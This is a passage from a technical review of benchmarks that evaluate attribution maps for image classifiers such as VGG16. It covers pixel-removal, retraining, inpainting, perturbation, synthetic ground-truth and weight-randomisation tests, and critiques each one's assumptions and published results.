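- Rank the pixels by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. This is equivalent to Hooker and colleagues' squaring.
- Keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so that a high accuracy counts as good.
- Fine-tune the original network on some of the altered images instead of training a new one.
- Fine-tune only the last layer, a version they call KAFT-C. With a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training rounds, it runs about 100 times as fast as full retraining.

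Fine-tuning only the last layer partly answers the objection that ROAR tests a different network. The earlier layers don't change, so the new last layer can only use features the original network already computes. But it can start using features that the original last layer ignored.

Cai and colleagues first compared the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small image collections, each with a different convolutional network. With 90% of the pixels removed, all three methods again scored worse than random on ROAR, and their order changed from one collection to another. When the test kept the highest-ranked pixels instead, Integrated Gradients always came first.

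Their evidence that the new tests are better is partly circular. On theoretical grounds, they expect Integrated Gradients to win, and they treat its wins as support for the tests. On ImageNet, they measured the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and removing the highest-ranked pixels. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on Swin-T, a vision transformer, where SmoothGrad scored 14.4. They explain the low score by weaknesses in Integrated Gradients rather than in the test, and suggest plausible mechanisms. They may be right, but they can't use the method's wins to validate the test and then use the test to diagnose the method's failure.

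Keeping the highest-ranked pixels doesn't prevent mask leakage either. If the kept pixels trace the outline of a bird on a plain background, the outline itself can reveal the class, and in this version of the test higher accuracy improves the score. Cai and colleagues oppose changing the filler as ROAD does, because methods such as Integrated Gradients measure importance relative to a particular baseline. They argue that the test should use the same baseline for missing pixels. But a plain baseline leaves the mask visible, so it is hard to match the baseline and also prevent leakage.

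### Shifting the image instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, criticise the deletion of whole pixels because a pixel keeps all its information until the test removes it. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second. One attribution map gives these pixels the values 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 1. The first map matches the real difference. But a retrained network can separate the classes using either pixel alone, so ROAR gives both maps the same score.

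GOAR subtracts a multiple of the attribution map from the image, so every pixel changes a little, in proportion to its attribution. The result may contain unnatural patterns that reveal the class to a retrained network, so GOAR adds noise and uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into a realistic image. It then retrains the classifier and counts how many images the classifier has misclassified at the current multiple or any smaller one. The count is cumulative because subtracting more of the map can make an image's class recognisable again.

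Park and colleagues compared ROAR, ROAD and GOAR on artificial data with 64 features, where they knew the direction that separates the two classes. They mixed this direction with increasing amounts of noise. ROAR and ROAD gave all the mixtures nearly the same score, while GOAR gave better scores to those closer to the true direction. On MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, GOAR also separated the attribution methods more clearly, with the gradient and SmoothGrad performing best.

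GOAR probably favours gradients because it uses the attribution map as a direction. A gradient is the direction in which a small step changes the score most, and in the artificial data it is also the correct answer by construction. Grad-CAM's map shows where the evidence is, but not whether a pixel should become brighter or darker, so subtracting it from an image has no clear meaning. Park and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

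GOAR still retrains the network, so it can't distinguish what the original network used from what the data contain. The diffusion step adds three to four minutes each time it processes CIFAR-10, and it may leave smooth, large-scale patterns in place. Cai and colleagues say that a generative model also makes it harder to control what the test changes. Park and colleagues themselves accept that deleting pixels is reasonable when the goal is to rank individual pixels by importance, which is what the VGG16 benchmarks use attribution maps to do.

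## Can pixels be removed without taking the network outside what it knows?

Less drastic repairs than ROAR keep the original network, or adjust it only slightly, and try to make the altered images familiar to it.

### Training on random holes

One such repair comes from work on text classifiers. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* starts by conceding that when a single trained network's confidence falls after a deletion, it falls because the input changed. Training on such inputs might have kept the confidence from falling, but it would have produced a different network.

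On this view, the real problem is that the size of the fall can depend on things other than what the network learned from data. Suppose a network learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and the test then replaces the word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. The network can't have learned from the training data how to respond to the mask, so its response depends largely on its random starting weights and its training settings. Any importance score that compares a word with the mask also depends largely on these, although people who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the network learned from data.

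The proposed remedy adds a second copy of every input to each training batch. The copy has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Because no attribution method chooses the words, the training doesn't favour any method, and one network can be used to test them all. Accuracy on intact text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on text with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the replacement rule made little difference.

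Training a network on inputs with missing words can change which attribution method scores better. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the researchers compared LIME with Anchors, which searches for a few words that almost guarantee the prediction. They measured sufficiency, where lower is better. Anchors scored better than LIME on the ordinary network (11.9 against 20.0) but worse on the network trained with missing words (31.0 against 27.1). However, each network had its own set of explanations, so the reversal isn't purely an effect of the test.

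The researchers recommend using the newly trained network for the task itself, so that the explained network and the tested network are the same. That doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing VGG16. If they fine-tune it on images with missing pixels, they no longer have to assume that a network's response to such images is meaningful without training on them, but they do have to assume that the fine-tuned network relies on the same evidence as the original.

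### One missing patch at a time, on VGG16

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, apply the idea to photographs and include VGG16. Their test works like this:

1. Divide each image into 16 patches. Fine-tune the network on ImageNet, with one random patch set to the mean colour in half of the training images.
2. Take a test image, delete each patch in turn, restoring it before deleting the next, and record how far the logit of the labelled class falls.
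3. Add up the attributions in each patch and compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls. Average over all images. A score of 1 is perfect.

The training and test sets contain intact and altered images in exactly the same proportions, with an intact image 16 times as common as an image with any particular patch missing. The masks can't reveal the class, because the test deletes the same 16 patches from every image, regardless of the image's content or its attribution map. The mutual information between class and mask, written I(C;M) in the notation used for ROAD, is therefore zero.

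Fine-tuning had the following effect on VGG16's accuracy:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intact images | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| Most damaging patch missing from each image | 36.4% | 46.3% |

The loss from the most damaging patch shrank from 35 points to 26. Hesse and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to missing information. The nine-point improvement is harder to interpret, because the network may have stopped reacting to the blank square itself, or it may have learned to rely instead on evidence it previously ignored.

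Three checks suggest that the fine-tuned VGG16 stayed close to the original. The probabilities that the two networks gave the labelled class differed by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original VGG16 and ResNet-50. Grad-CAM maps differed by 0.039 between the original and fine-tuned VGG16, compared with 0.193 between the original and ResNet-50. For a few randomly chosen channels in the last convolutional layer, largely the same photographs produced the strongest responses before and after fine-tuning.

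These checks are reassuring about intact images. They say less about images with holes, where fine-tuning rewards the network for finding other evidence.

### Does the order of methods change?

Hesse and colleagues plot their VGG16 scores but don't list the values. Most methods score higher on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, and the ranking is fairly stable across VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On VGG16, maps computed from logits score better than those computed from probabilities.

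For ResNet-50 they give exact scores on three tests. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | Cumulative deletion | Single patches, original network | Single patches, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Saliency | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
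| Gradient times input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Fine-tuning moves Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline from fifth place to first among the 19 combinations of method and settings that appear in all three tests. Its score hardly changes, but Grad-CAM's falls by almost a third.

Even so, most of the change in ranking from ordinary deletion comes from deleting patches singly instead of cumulatively, rather than from fine-tuning. The single-patch rankings on the original and fine-tuned networks have a rank correlation of 0.89. Cumulative deletion has a correlation of only 0.64 with single-patch deletion on the original network and 0.37 with single-patch deletion on the fine-tuned one, calculated from the published scores.

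Another experiment suggests that this happens because a map normally describes the untouched image, but the later steps of cumulative deletion apply it to an image that has lost most of its patches. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every deletion, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients became the best methods on the cumulative test. Deleting only one patch from the original image in each test keeps the tested image close to the one the map explains.

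The drawback is the added assumption that the effect of removing one patch measures its importance. Hesse and colleagues accept this as a simplification, but it brings back the redundancy problem and the circularity for occlusion. It may also help explain why BagNet-33 had the highest score in the study, 0.797. That network adds up evidence from small regions separately, so the effect of a patch depends little on the others.

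The test gives very repeatable rankings. Replacing pixels with noise or blur instead of the mean colour produces rankings that correlate with the original at 0.99 and 0.96, and rankings from five fine-tuning runs with different random seeds correlate at 0.996 or more. The main argument that the rankings are also more accurate is that the training and test images match.

### Removing part of the important region

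*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the network on images with randomly chosen pixels or patches removed, up to a fraction β of the image. To score a map, it removes a random fraction α of the s highest-ranked pixels, but never more than β of the image. The MoRF score is the resulting fall in accuracy, averaged over several random draws. A LeRF version removes random pixels from outside the top s, so a small fall is good. The paper checks this test against maps whose correct order is known.

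Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, β is 0.1 and α is 0.5. The test removes 50 of the top 100 pixels, or 100 of the top 200. It also removes only 100 of the top 500, because of the cap.

The network is then used to the number of missing pixels, but not necessarily to their arrangement. If fine-tuning scatters 100 missing pixels over the whole image, about a tenth of any area is missing. But if a map's top 200 pixels form one solid region, the test removes half of that region. The fine-tuning images therefore match the test images less closely than they do in the single-patch test.

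To create maps with a known order, Zheng and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise into maps from SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM. A good measure should rank the cleanest map first and pure noise last. The table shows how well the MoRF rankings matched that order on versions of ResNet, with the signs reversed from the paper so that 1 is perfect and −1 is completely backwards:

| Images and maps | Ordinary deletion | ROAR | Random partial removal, original network | Random partial removal, fine-tuned network |
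|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This is better evidence than stability, because a consistently wrong measure would be stable but fail this test. Ordinary deletion failed badly on CIFAR-100, where noisier Grad-CAM maps generally got better scores. That fits the VGG16 result, where scattering deletions within Grad-CAM's region lowered the network's score faster than following Grad-CAM's order.

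Fine-tuning accounts for only part of these results. In three of the four rows, random partial removal already gave perfect results on the original network. In the LeRF direction, all four tests recovered the correct order on both image collections, so someone who wanted only to detect noise in a map could have run ordinary deletion in reverse. Fine-tuning helped more on readings from industrial sensors, where it raised the LeRF agreement from 0.53 to 0.86.

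A perfect score in this experiment also doesn't show that the measure can rank different attribution methods. Adding noise makes a map less accurate and more scattered, so a measure that only scored how solid the regions are would also rank the maps correctly. Comparing Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients is harder because their maps differ in shape for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues prove that their MoRF score can also indicate how many pixels matter. They assume that pixels fall into tiers of equal importance, that the map ranks the tiers correctly, and that the fine-tuned network handles the missing pixels perfectly. Under these assumptions, the score doesn't fall as s grows within the top tier. It declines once s exceeds the size of that tier and the cap has taken effect, because the same number of removals now includes less important pixels. In the example above,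 the cap takes effect at 200 pixels, so with a top tier of 300 pixels, the score would decline after 300. A top tier of 100 would be harder to identify, since the score could peak anywhere between 100 and 200.

### Painting something plausible into the gap

Generative filling leaves the network alone and changes the replacement rule. An inpainting model learns from many pictures which contents are likely in a gap, given what surrounds it. If v is the visible part of the image and m is one possible filling, the class probability averaged over all fillings is

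p(class | v) = Σₘ p(m | v) · p(class | v, m).

The inpainting model gives p(m | v), and the classifier gives p(class | v, m). In practice, a benchmark samples one or a few fillings instead of summing over all of them.

Inpainting removes the assumption that a network responds sensibly to grey squares, but it adds the assumption that the painted content carries no evidence about the class, which can easily be false. Suppose a classifier gives "locomotive" a probability of 0.9 when a locomotive is visible and 0.1 when only the rails are. The benchmark removes the locomotive, and the inpainting model, using the rails as context, paints a new one in 80% of its attempts. The average probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The score falls by only 0.16, although the classifier depends heavily on the locomotive.

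Inpainting a region measures only how much the region adds to what can be predicted from its surroundings. The result also depends on what the inpainting model has learned. A model that has learned that trains run on rails will make a locomotive look less important than a model that hasn't, even if the classifier is the same.

The filling can also introduce new objects or features. If the generative model replaces a car with a bus, the probability of "car" falls partly because the picture now contains evidence for "bus". The generative network in the ROAD study sometimes added markings to a dog, which is a mild case of this problem. Blücher and colleagues had only indirect evidence that their diffusion fillings did not restore the removed objects.

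Experiments on text show that replacing words with plausible content can lower accuracy more than replacing them with an artificial symbol. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* used a language model to propose replacements for randomly removed words and averaged the classifier's predictions over them. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best replacement rule. The paper treats low accuracy as a sign that inputs are unfamiliar, but it can also mean that the replacements changed the meaning of a natural input. If a language model fills the gap in "the film was ___" with "great" where the reviewer wrote "terrible", the sentence is familiar and the prediction should change.

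A generator can even produce the effect that it is supposed to measure. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, study systems that score how unusual the events in a video are. They describe each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, and use a diffusion model to regenerate the video's features with parts of the graph missing. They work with these features, not with pixels, but two of their precautions would suit an image benchmark:

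- They compare each altered version with a version regenerated from the complete graph, not with the original features. Any damage from regeneration itself then affects both sides.
- They also delete the same number of graph nodes at random. Deleting the outcomes and the events leading to them changed the scores of all six detectors far more than random deletion did, although both moved the features about as far.

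They train the generator only to reconstruct features. When they also trained it to make the altered versions differ, the detectors' scores tracked how far the features had moved instead of which content was missing. Even without that training, the contrast with random deletion depended on how they trained the graph's numerical representation, and it disappeared when they dropped one of the training objectives. Attributing a drop in score after inpainting to the classifier therefore requires a control of this kind.

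### Perturbing pixels instead of deleting them

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid holes altogether. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255. They change every value by 1, up or down, in whichever direction increases the network's error. If g is the gradient of the error and ε is 1/255, the change is

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ).

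This is the fast gradient sign method, a standard adversarial attack. People can't see the difference, but the network usually changes its prediction, and the test can skip images where it doesn't. The test then restores the original pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the probability of the class recovers. A larger area under the resulting probability curve is better.

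For such small changes, restoring only the pixels in a region R removes approximately ε · Σ |gᵢ| of the error that the attack added, where the sum is over the pixels in R. A region therefore counts as important in this test if the network's output is sensitive to slight changes there.

Restoring a pixel after the attack has a different effect from deleting it. In the earlier linear example with weights of 3 and 1, deleting the second pixel lowers the score more because its value is larger. But restoring the first pixel after the attack recovers three times as much of the score as restoring the second, because the recovery depends only on the weights.

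The formula also shows which map should win. To a first approximation, the best ordering sorts pixels by |gᵢ|, which is the order of the saliency map. The test is nearly circular for gradient methods, much as single-patch deletion is for occlusion. The results fit this expectation. Nieradzik and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods and two dummy maps on ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays, with five convolutional networks for each. VGG16 was not among them, although RepVGG-B0, a newer design in the same style, was. Here are some of the averages over the 15 combinations:

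| Map | Perturbation (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.295 |
| Gradient | 0.544 | 0.293 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.496 | 0.321 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.488 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.310 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.332 |
| Random values | 0.281 | 0.302 |

SmoothGrad ranked first and the gradient second. SmoothGrad may have done better because it averages the gradient over images close to the original, and the attacked image is also close to the original.

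The dummy maps are the best evidence that the new test improves on deletion. The new test ranked random values last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. Deletion ranked random values last in only two, and on average rated them above Grad-CAM. Insertion onto a blurred image put each dummy map in its expected place in 12 combinations.

The evidence from consistency is weaker than it looks. Nieradzik and colleagues compared the rankings from the 15 combinations using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of maps that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.47 for perturbation, 0.43 for insertion onto a blurred image and 0.24 for deletion. The published correlation matrices for deletion and blurred insertion show that those two averages include each ranking's perfect correlation with itself. Without those entries,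 the average falls to 0.18 for deletion and 0.39 for blurred insertion. The perturbation average would fall to 0.43 if it was calculated the same way.

The dummy maps inflate the figure further because they always came last under perturbation, which automatically puts 29 of the 120 pairs of maps in the same order. Without those pairs, τ is about 0.25 for the 14 real methods, meaning that two combinations of dataset and network order about 62% of the pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The dummy maps inflated the figure for blurred insertion less, which could account for all of perturbation's small lead over it.

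Nieradzik and colleagues also report that the probability rises in 97% of steps as they restore pixels, compared with 65% to 67% for insertion and deletion. They take this as a sign that the images stay close to the training distribution. But every change in the attack is meant to lower the probability, so to a first approximation undoing any of them raises it, and the curve would rise steadily even for a random map.

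It is also debatable whether the attacked images are familiar to the network. The attack succeeded on 95.8% of the chest X-rays, whereas a slight increase in brightness, to which Nieradzik and colleagues compare its effect, rarely changes a prediction, even though the attack hardly changes the images' colour histograms. The attack works by finding directions in which the network responds abnormally. The untrained VGG16 reached nearly perfect accuracy after small coordinated changes to its inputs, so such a response may have little to do with evidence that a network has learned to use.

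Sensitivity to an attack and importance overlap, since a region that the network ignores completely will have no effect under either test, but they can also differ. A network that confidently recognises a bird by its head may have almost no gradient there because of saturation, although deleting the head would destroy the classification. An attack can also lower the score by creating faint evidence for another class in an empty part of the background. Nieradzik and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which is that a class may depend on an object being absent, leaving no region to attack.

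The choice between these properties affects the ranking even when both tests avoid large, unfamiliar holes. Hesse and colleagues scored Grad-CAM at 0.236 and the saliency map at 0.127 on the fine-tuned ResNet-50. In Nieradzik and colleagues' averages, the gradient beat Grad-CAM by 0.544 to 0.477. The networks and datasets differ, but one would expect this reversal if one test measures the effect of losing a large patch and the other measures sensitivity to tiny changes in each pixel.

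## Do the winners also win when the right answer is known?

Better fillers, fine-tuning and removing pixels in both directions can make a perturbation benchmark more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. To check whether it ranks the right methods highest on VGG16, researchers need cases where they know the right answer without deleting pixels from a photograph.

To create cases where the correct attribution is known, researchers have designed tasks in which only one object determines the answer, cut connections in the network so that part of the image can't affect the output, or constructed inputs whose effect on an ordinary network they control. Each approach makes the test somewhat less realistic.

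### Questions about a single object

Arras and colleagues built their test, CLEVR-XAI, from computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Each of the 10,000 images shows 3 to 10 simple shapes on a plain grey surface. If a question asks for the colour of the only small metal cube, a good map should highlight that cube and not the other objects. The background contains no useful information, except that an object's shadow might help identify its shape.

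The network is a Relation Network, not a VGG. Four convolutional layers process the image without access to the question, and later layers combine pairs of image positions with the question to produce an answer. The test uses only the questions the network answered correctly, which were 98.2% of the 39,761 single-object questions.

If the relevant object covers K pixels, the test computes two scores:

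- Mass accuracy is the attribution inside the object divided by the total attribution.
- Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the object. Like a deletion test, it depends only on the order of the pixels.

Higher is better for both:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, large objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
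| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

Grad-CAM's last place is the biggest difference from the VGG16 deletion results of Schulz and colleagues, where it beat LRP and Integrated Gradients. Its coarse map is part of the reason, since Grad-CAM does much better on large objects. Arras and colleagues also blame the way Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions before weighting the feature channels. This averaging is probably especially harmful here because the convolutional layers don't receive the question as input. The network selects the relevant object only after these layers, and averaging over positions discards much of the information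 about which object it selected.

Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on these questions, then reused them on 100,000 more complex questions about the same images. The methods ranked in largely the same order. Tuning every method is fairer than tuning only one, but the results depend heavily on the settings. Integrated Gradients' mass accuracy drops from 0.71 to 0.27 with the black baseline its inventors used, and LRP performs very poorly if every layer uses a rule close to the basic one. Samek, one of the three authors, also helped invent LRP.

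The test assumes that the network uses the object the question is about. This is hard to doubt for questions about colour, because the answer is visible only on that object. When Arras and colleagues repeated the tuning and scoring with colour questions alone, the scores of the top three methods rose by at most 0.02. That suggests the network also relies on the object for other questions, though it doesn't show which part of the object matters.

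### Photographs that can't affect the output

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) used real photographs and networks trained on ImageNet, including VGG11 and VGG19, the smallest and largest members of VGG16's family. They arranged four photographs in a 2×2 grid and measured the share of a map's positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. An evenly spread map scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1.

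In the simplest version, called GridPG, the network processes the whole grid, so a map for the dog in one corner may highlight a similar dog in another. That could be an error in the attribution method, or the network could be using the second dog as evidence.

A version called DiFull removes this ambiguity by running the convolutional layers on each photograph separately and giving each its own copy of the classification layers. The score for the top-left photograph then can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is wrong. Rao and colleagues put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class.

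Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were nearly perfect on DiFull, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the score. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. As in CLEVR-XAI, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, which discards the information about which positions matter.

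RISE did poorly too. Rao and colleagues blame its random masks, which give credit to irrelevant pixels that happen to be visible together with relevant ones. They used 1,000 masks, a quarter of the number that Petsiuk and colleagues used on VGG16. The scoring may also have contributed, because RISE can give irrelevant pixels a positive value instead of zero. If it gave every pixel in the correct photograph 0.5 and every other pixel 0.4, the map would score only 0.29. A deletion test would not penalise that map, because the order of its pixels is perfect.

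A good DiFull score is necessary for a faithful map but not sufficient. A map that coloured the whole top-left photograph evenly would get a perfect score without showing which parts of it the network used. This is why occlusion can pass DiFull and still rank near the bottom of the VGG16 deletion comparison.

On GridPG, Rao and colleagues found that LRP did well at every depth of the network, while the other backpropagation methods did poorly for maps computed at the input. LRP localised poorly when its rule used γ at or below 0.01, but did well with larger values or only positive contributions. Rao and colleagues suggest that suppressing negative contributions preserves the signs assigned in the last layers, which helps on a test that counts only positive attribution. They also show that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, and can highlight pixels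 that don't affect the output.

Grad-CAM did well on GridPG, but its task is easier because it explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients localised about as well when Rao and colleagues applied them at that same layer. On VGG19, blurring input-level Integrated Gradients maps made them score higher than Grad-CAM. Some of Grad-CAM's lead over these methods on VGG16 may therefore come from the layer where it is applied and the smoothness of its maps.

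### Inputs made for the network

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) object in *Do Explanations Explain?* that a network may not learn the features CLEVR-XAI's designers intended. They instead use the network itself to create features with known effects.

They start with an image of random noise and adjust one patch, A, until it activates a chosen class. They then create a second patch, N, that activates another class but has no effect on the first. If s is the score of the first class, N has to satisfy two conditions:

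s(A and N) = s(A only)

s(N only) = s(neither patch)

A map for the first class should therefore give N no credit. In another experiment, each of two patches supports its own class, and the map should switch from one patch to the other when the user asks about the other class. The table shows results for an ImageNet-trained network, where lower is better in both columns:

| Method | Attribution to the patch with no effect | Overlap between the maps for two classes |
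|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 |

Extremal Perturbations searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. Grad-CAM ranks near the top and Guided Backpropagation near the bottom, almost the reverse of the CLEVR-XAI ranking. The study didn't test LRP.

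A third experiment shows why one score isn't enough to judge a method. Khakzar and colleagues created two patches that were each sufficient for the same class, and measured whether each method highlighted both. Guided Backpropagation scored best, but it had also highlighted patches that had no effect, so it may highlight everything. Extremal Perturbations scored worst because it searches for the smallest sufficient region, which only has to include one of the patches.

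The known answers are also only approximate. Removing a patch that should have had no effect still changed the output by about 7% on average. The optimisation also only requires the patch as a whole to have no effect. If half its pixels raised the score by 5 and the other half lowered it by 5, the patch would meet this requirement, but a correct pixel-level map would highlight both halves. This could partly explain the gradient's bad result.

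Khakzar and colleagues answer the concern about unnatural inputs by arguing that an attribution method should work on any input, including noise with patches in it. That is reasonable if the question is whether a method obeys a rule, but it doesn't tell us how often the method would break the rule on ordinary photographs. Their test also defines importance by removal, as the deletion benchmark does, so it can't settle whether removal is the right criterion.

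### Maps that survive a randomised network

Another kind of test doesn't require knowing which pixels matter. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map can't explain what a network has learned if it stays the same after the learned weights are erased. They replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and checked whether its maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

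"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether attribution maps change when a network's weights are randomized, using Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were mixed: their maps still looked similar to the originals, but the signs of the attributions changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

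Schulz and colleagues ran the weight test on the same VGG16 they used for their deletion benchmark. Randomising only the last dense layer lowered similarity by about 0.4 for IBA's maps and by more for those of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and LRP changed little even when much of the network was random. Schulz and colleagues conclude that these two methods don't explain the prediction faithfully. Yet both had scored higher than SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients when the deletion benchmark removed 8×8 tiles.

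Sixt, Granz and Landgraf gave a mathematical explanation for such failures in 2019. According to Arras and colleagues' summary, the backward pass of several methods, including LRP and Guided Backpropagation, converges to a single direction, so their attribution maps no longer depend on the higher layers.

This can happen when a rule passes back only positive shares. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the split is 60–40 after one layer, 52–48 after two and 50.4–49.6 after three. Starting at the second neuron leads to nearly the same split, so after enough layers the result no longer shows where the relevance began.

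CLEVR-XAI provides some evidence that this convergence isn't complete in every network. LRP and Guided Backpropagation placed most of their attribution on the object the question was about. Guided Backpropagation put 58% of its attribution on that object and 72% on all objects together, so about four-fifths of what it gave to objects went to the right one. The convolutional layers had no access to the question, so information from the higher layers must have reached the map. But that network has only four convolutional layers, while VGG16 has 13, which gives the information more chances to be lost.

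### Is the randomisation test itself reliable?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the weight-randomisation test can't rank attribution methods. Several of these researchers, including Binder, Samek, Montavon and Müller, had helped to invent LRP. They found the same conflict in their experiments, where Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the perturbation test but did worse on the randomisation test.

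Part of their explanation is that the test rewards noise. The usual similarity measure, SSIM, compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

(2·cov(A,B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C),

where A and B are the maps before and after randomisation and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.9 gives 0.90, and a covariance of zero gives 0.005. A method that produced new random noise each time would therefore pass almost perfectly. The noisy gradient has a similar advantage over smoother methods.

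Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when the upper layers of a network are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. They illustrate this on VGG16 by keeping the layers up to layer 12 and randomising the rest. In LRP maps for a few photographs, grass, skin and water stayed mostly irrelevant, while outlines and facial features stayed prominent.

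This is a good reason not to count every unchanged region as a failure. It is weaker once the lower layers are random too, because they may then respond to different things. It is therefore not an adequate defence of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments even when no learned weights remained.

The pictures can also make a method look less sensitive than it is. If a photograph contains one prominent object, maps for trained and random networks may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object and trained different networks to base their answer on different objects. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object and gave maps that differed from those of a random network. The paper concludes that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer either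 method.

Researchers still use the original randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed after randomisation and treats this as evidence that they show what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because maps of random noise would also change.

The randomisation and deletion tests can still complement each other. Random noise passes the randomisation test but does badly in a sound deletion test. An edge detector, which beat real attribution methods in one of Tomsett and colleagues' removal tests, fails the randomisation test because it doesn't use the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation is harder to judge because it may score well at deletion only because object outlines matter to almost any classifier. In that case, a good score would be little evidence about this particular VGG16.

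### The bounding-box scores on VGG16

Schulz and colleagues also tested whether maps highlight the labelled object. They took 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which the box around the object covered less than a third of the image. If the box contained n pixels, they counted how many of the map's top n pixels lay inside it. This is the same calculation as rank accuracy in CLEVR-XAI, but with a box instead of an exact outline. Here are some of the VGG16 results:

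| Method | Share of top pixels inside the box |
|---|---|
| IBA, β = 10/k | 0.593 |
| LRP, second rule | 0.441 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.419 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.404 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.399 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.399 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.397 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 |
| Saliency | 0.393 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.373 |
| Occlusion with 14×14 patches | 0.358 |
| Random | 0.167 |

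Over all 16 non-random rows that Schulz and colleagues report, the rank correlation between these scores and the deletion scores with 8×8 tiles is 0.87, and it is still 0.78 without the four versions of IBA. Methods that score well at deletion also tend to find the object. But the six methods from PatternAttribution to saliency differ by only 0.011 on the box test, so it can hardly confirm their order. LRP's higher score is also subject to a selection effect, because Schulz and colleagues included the second rule for its better results on this test.

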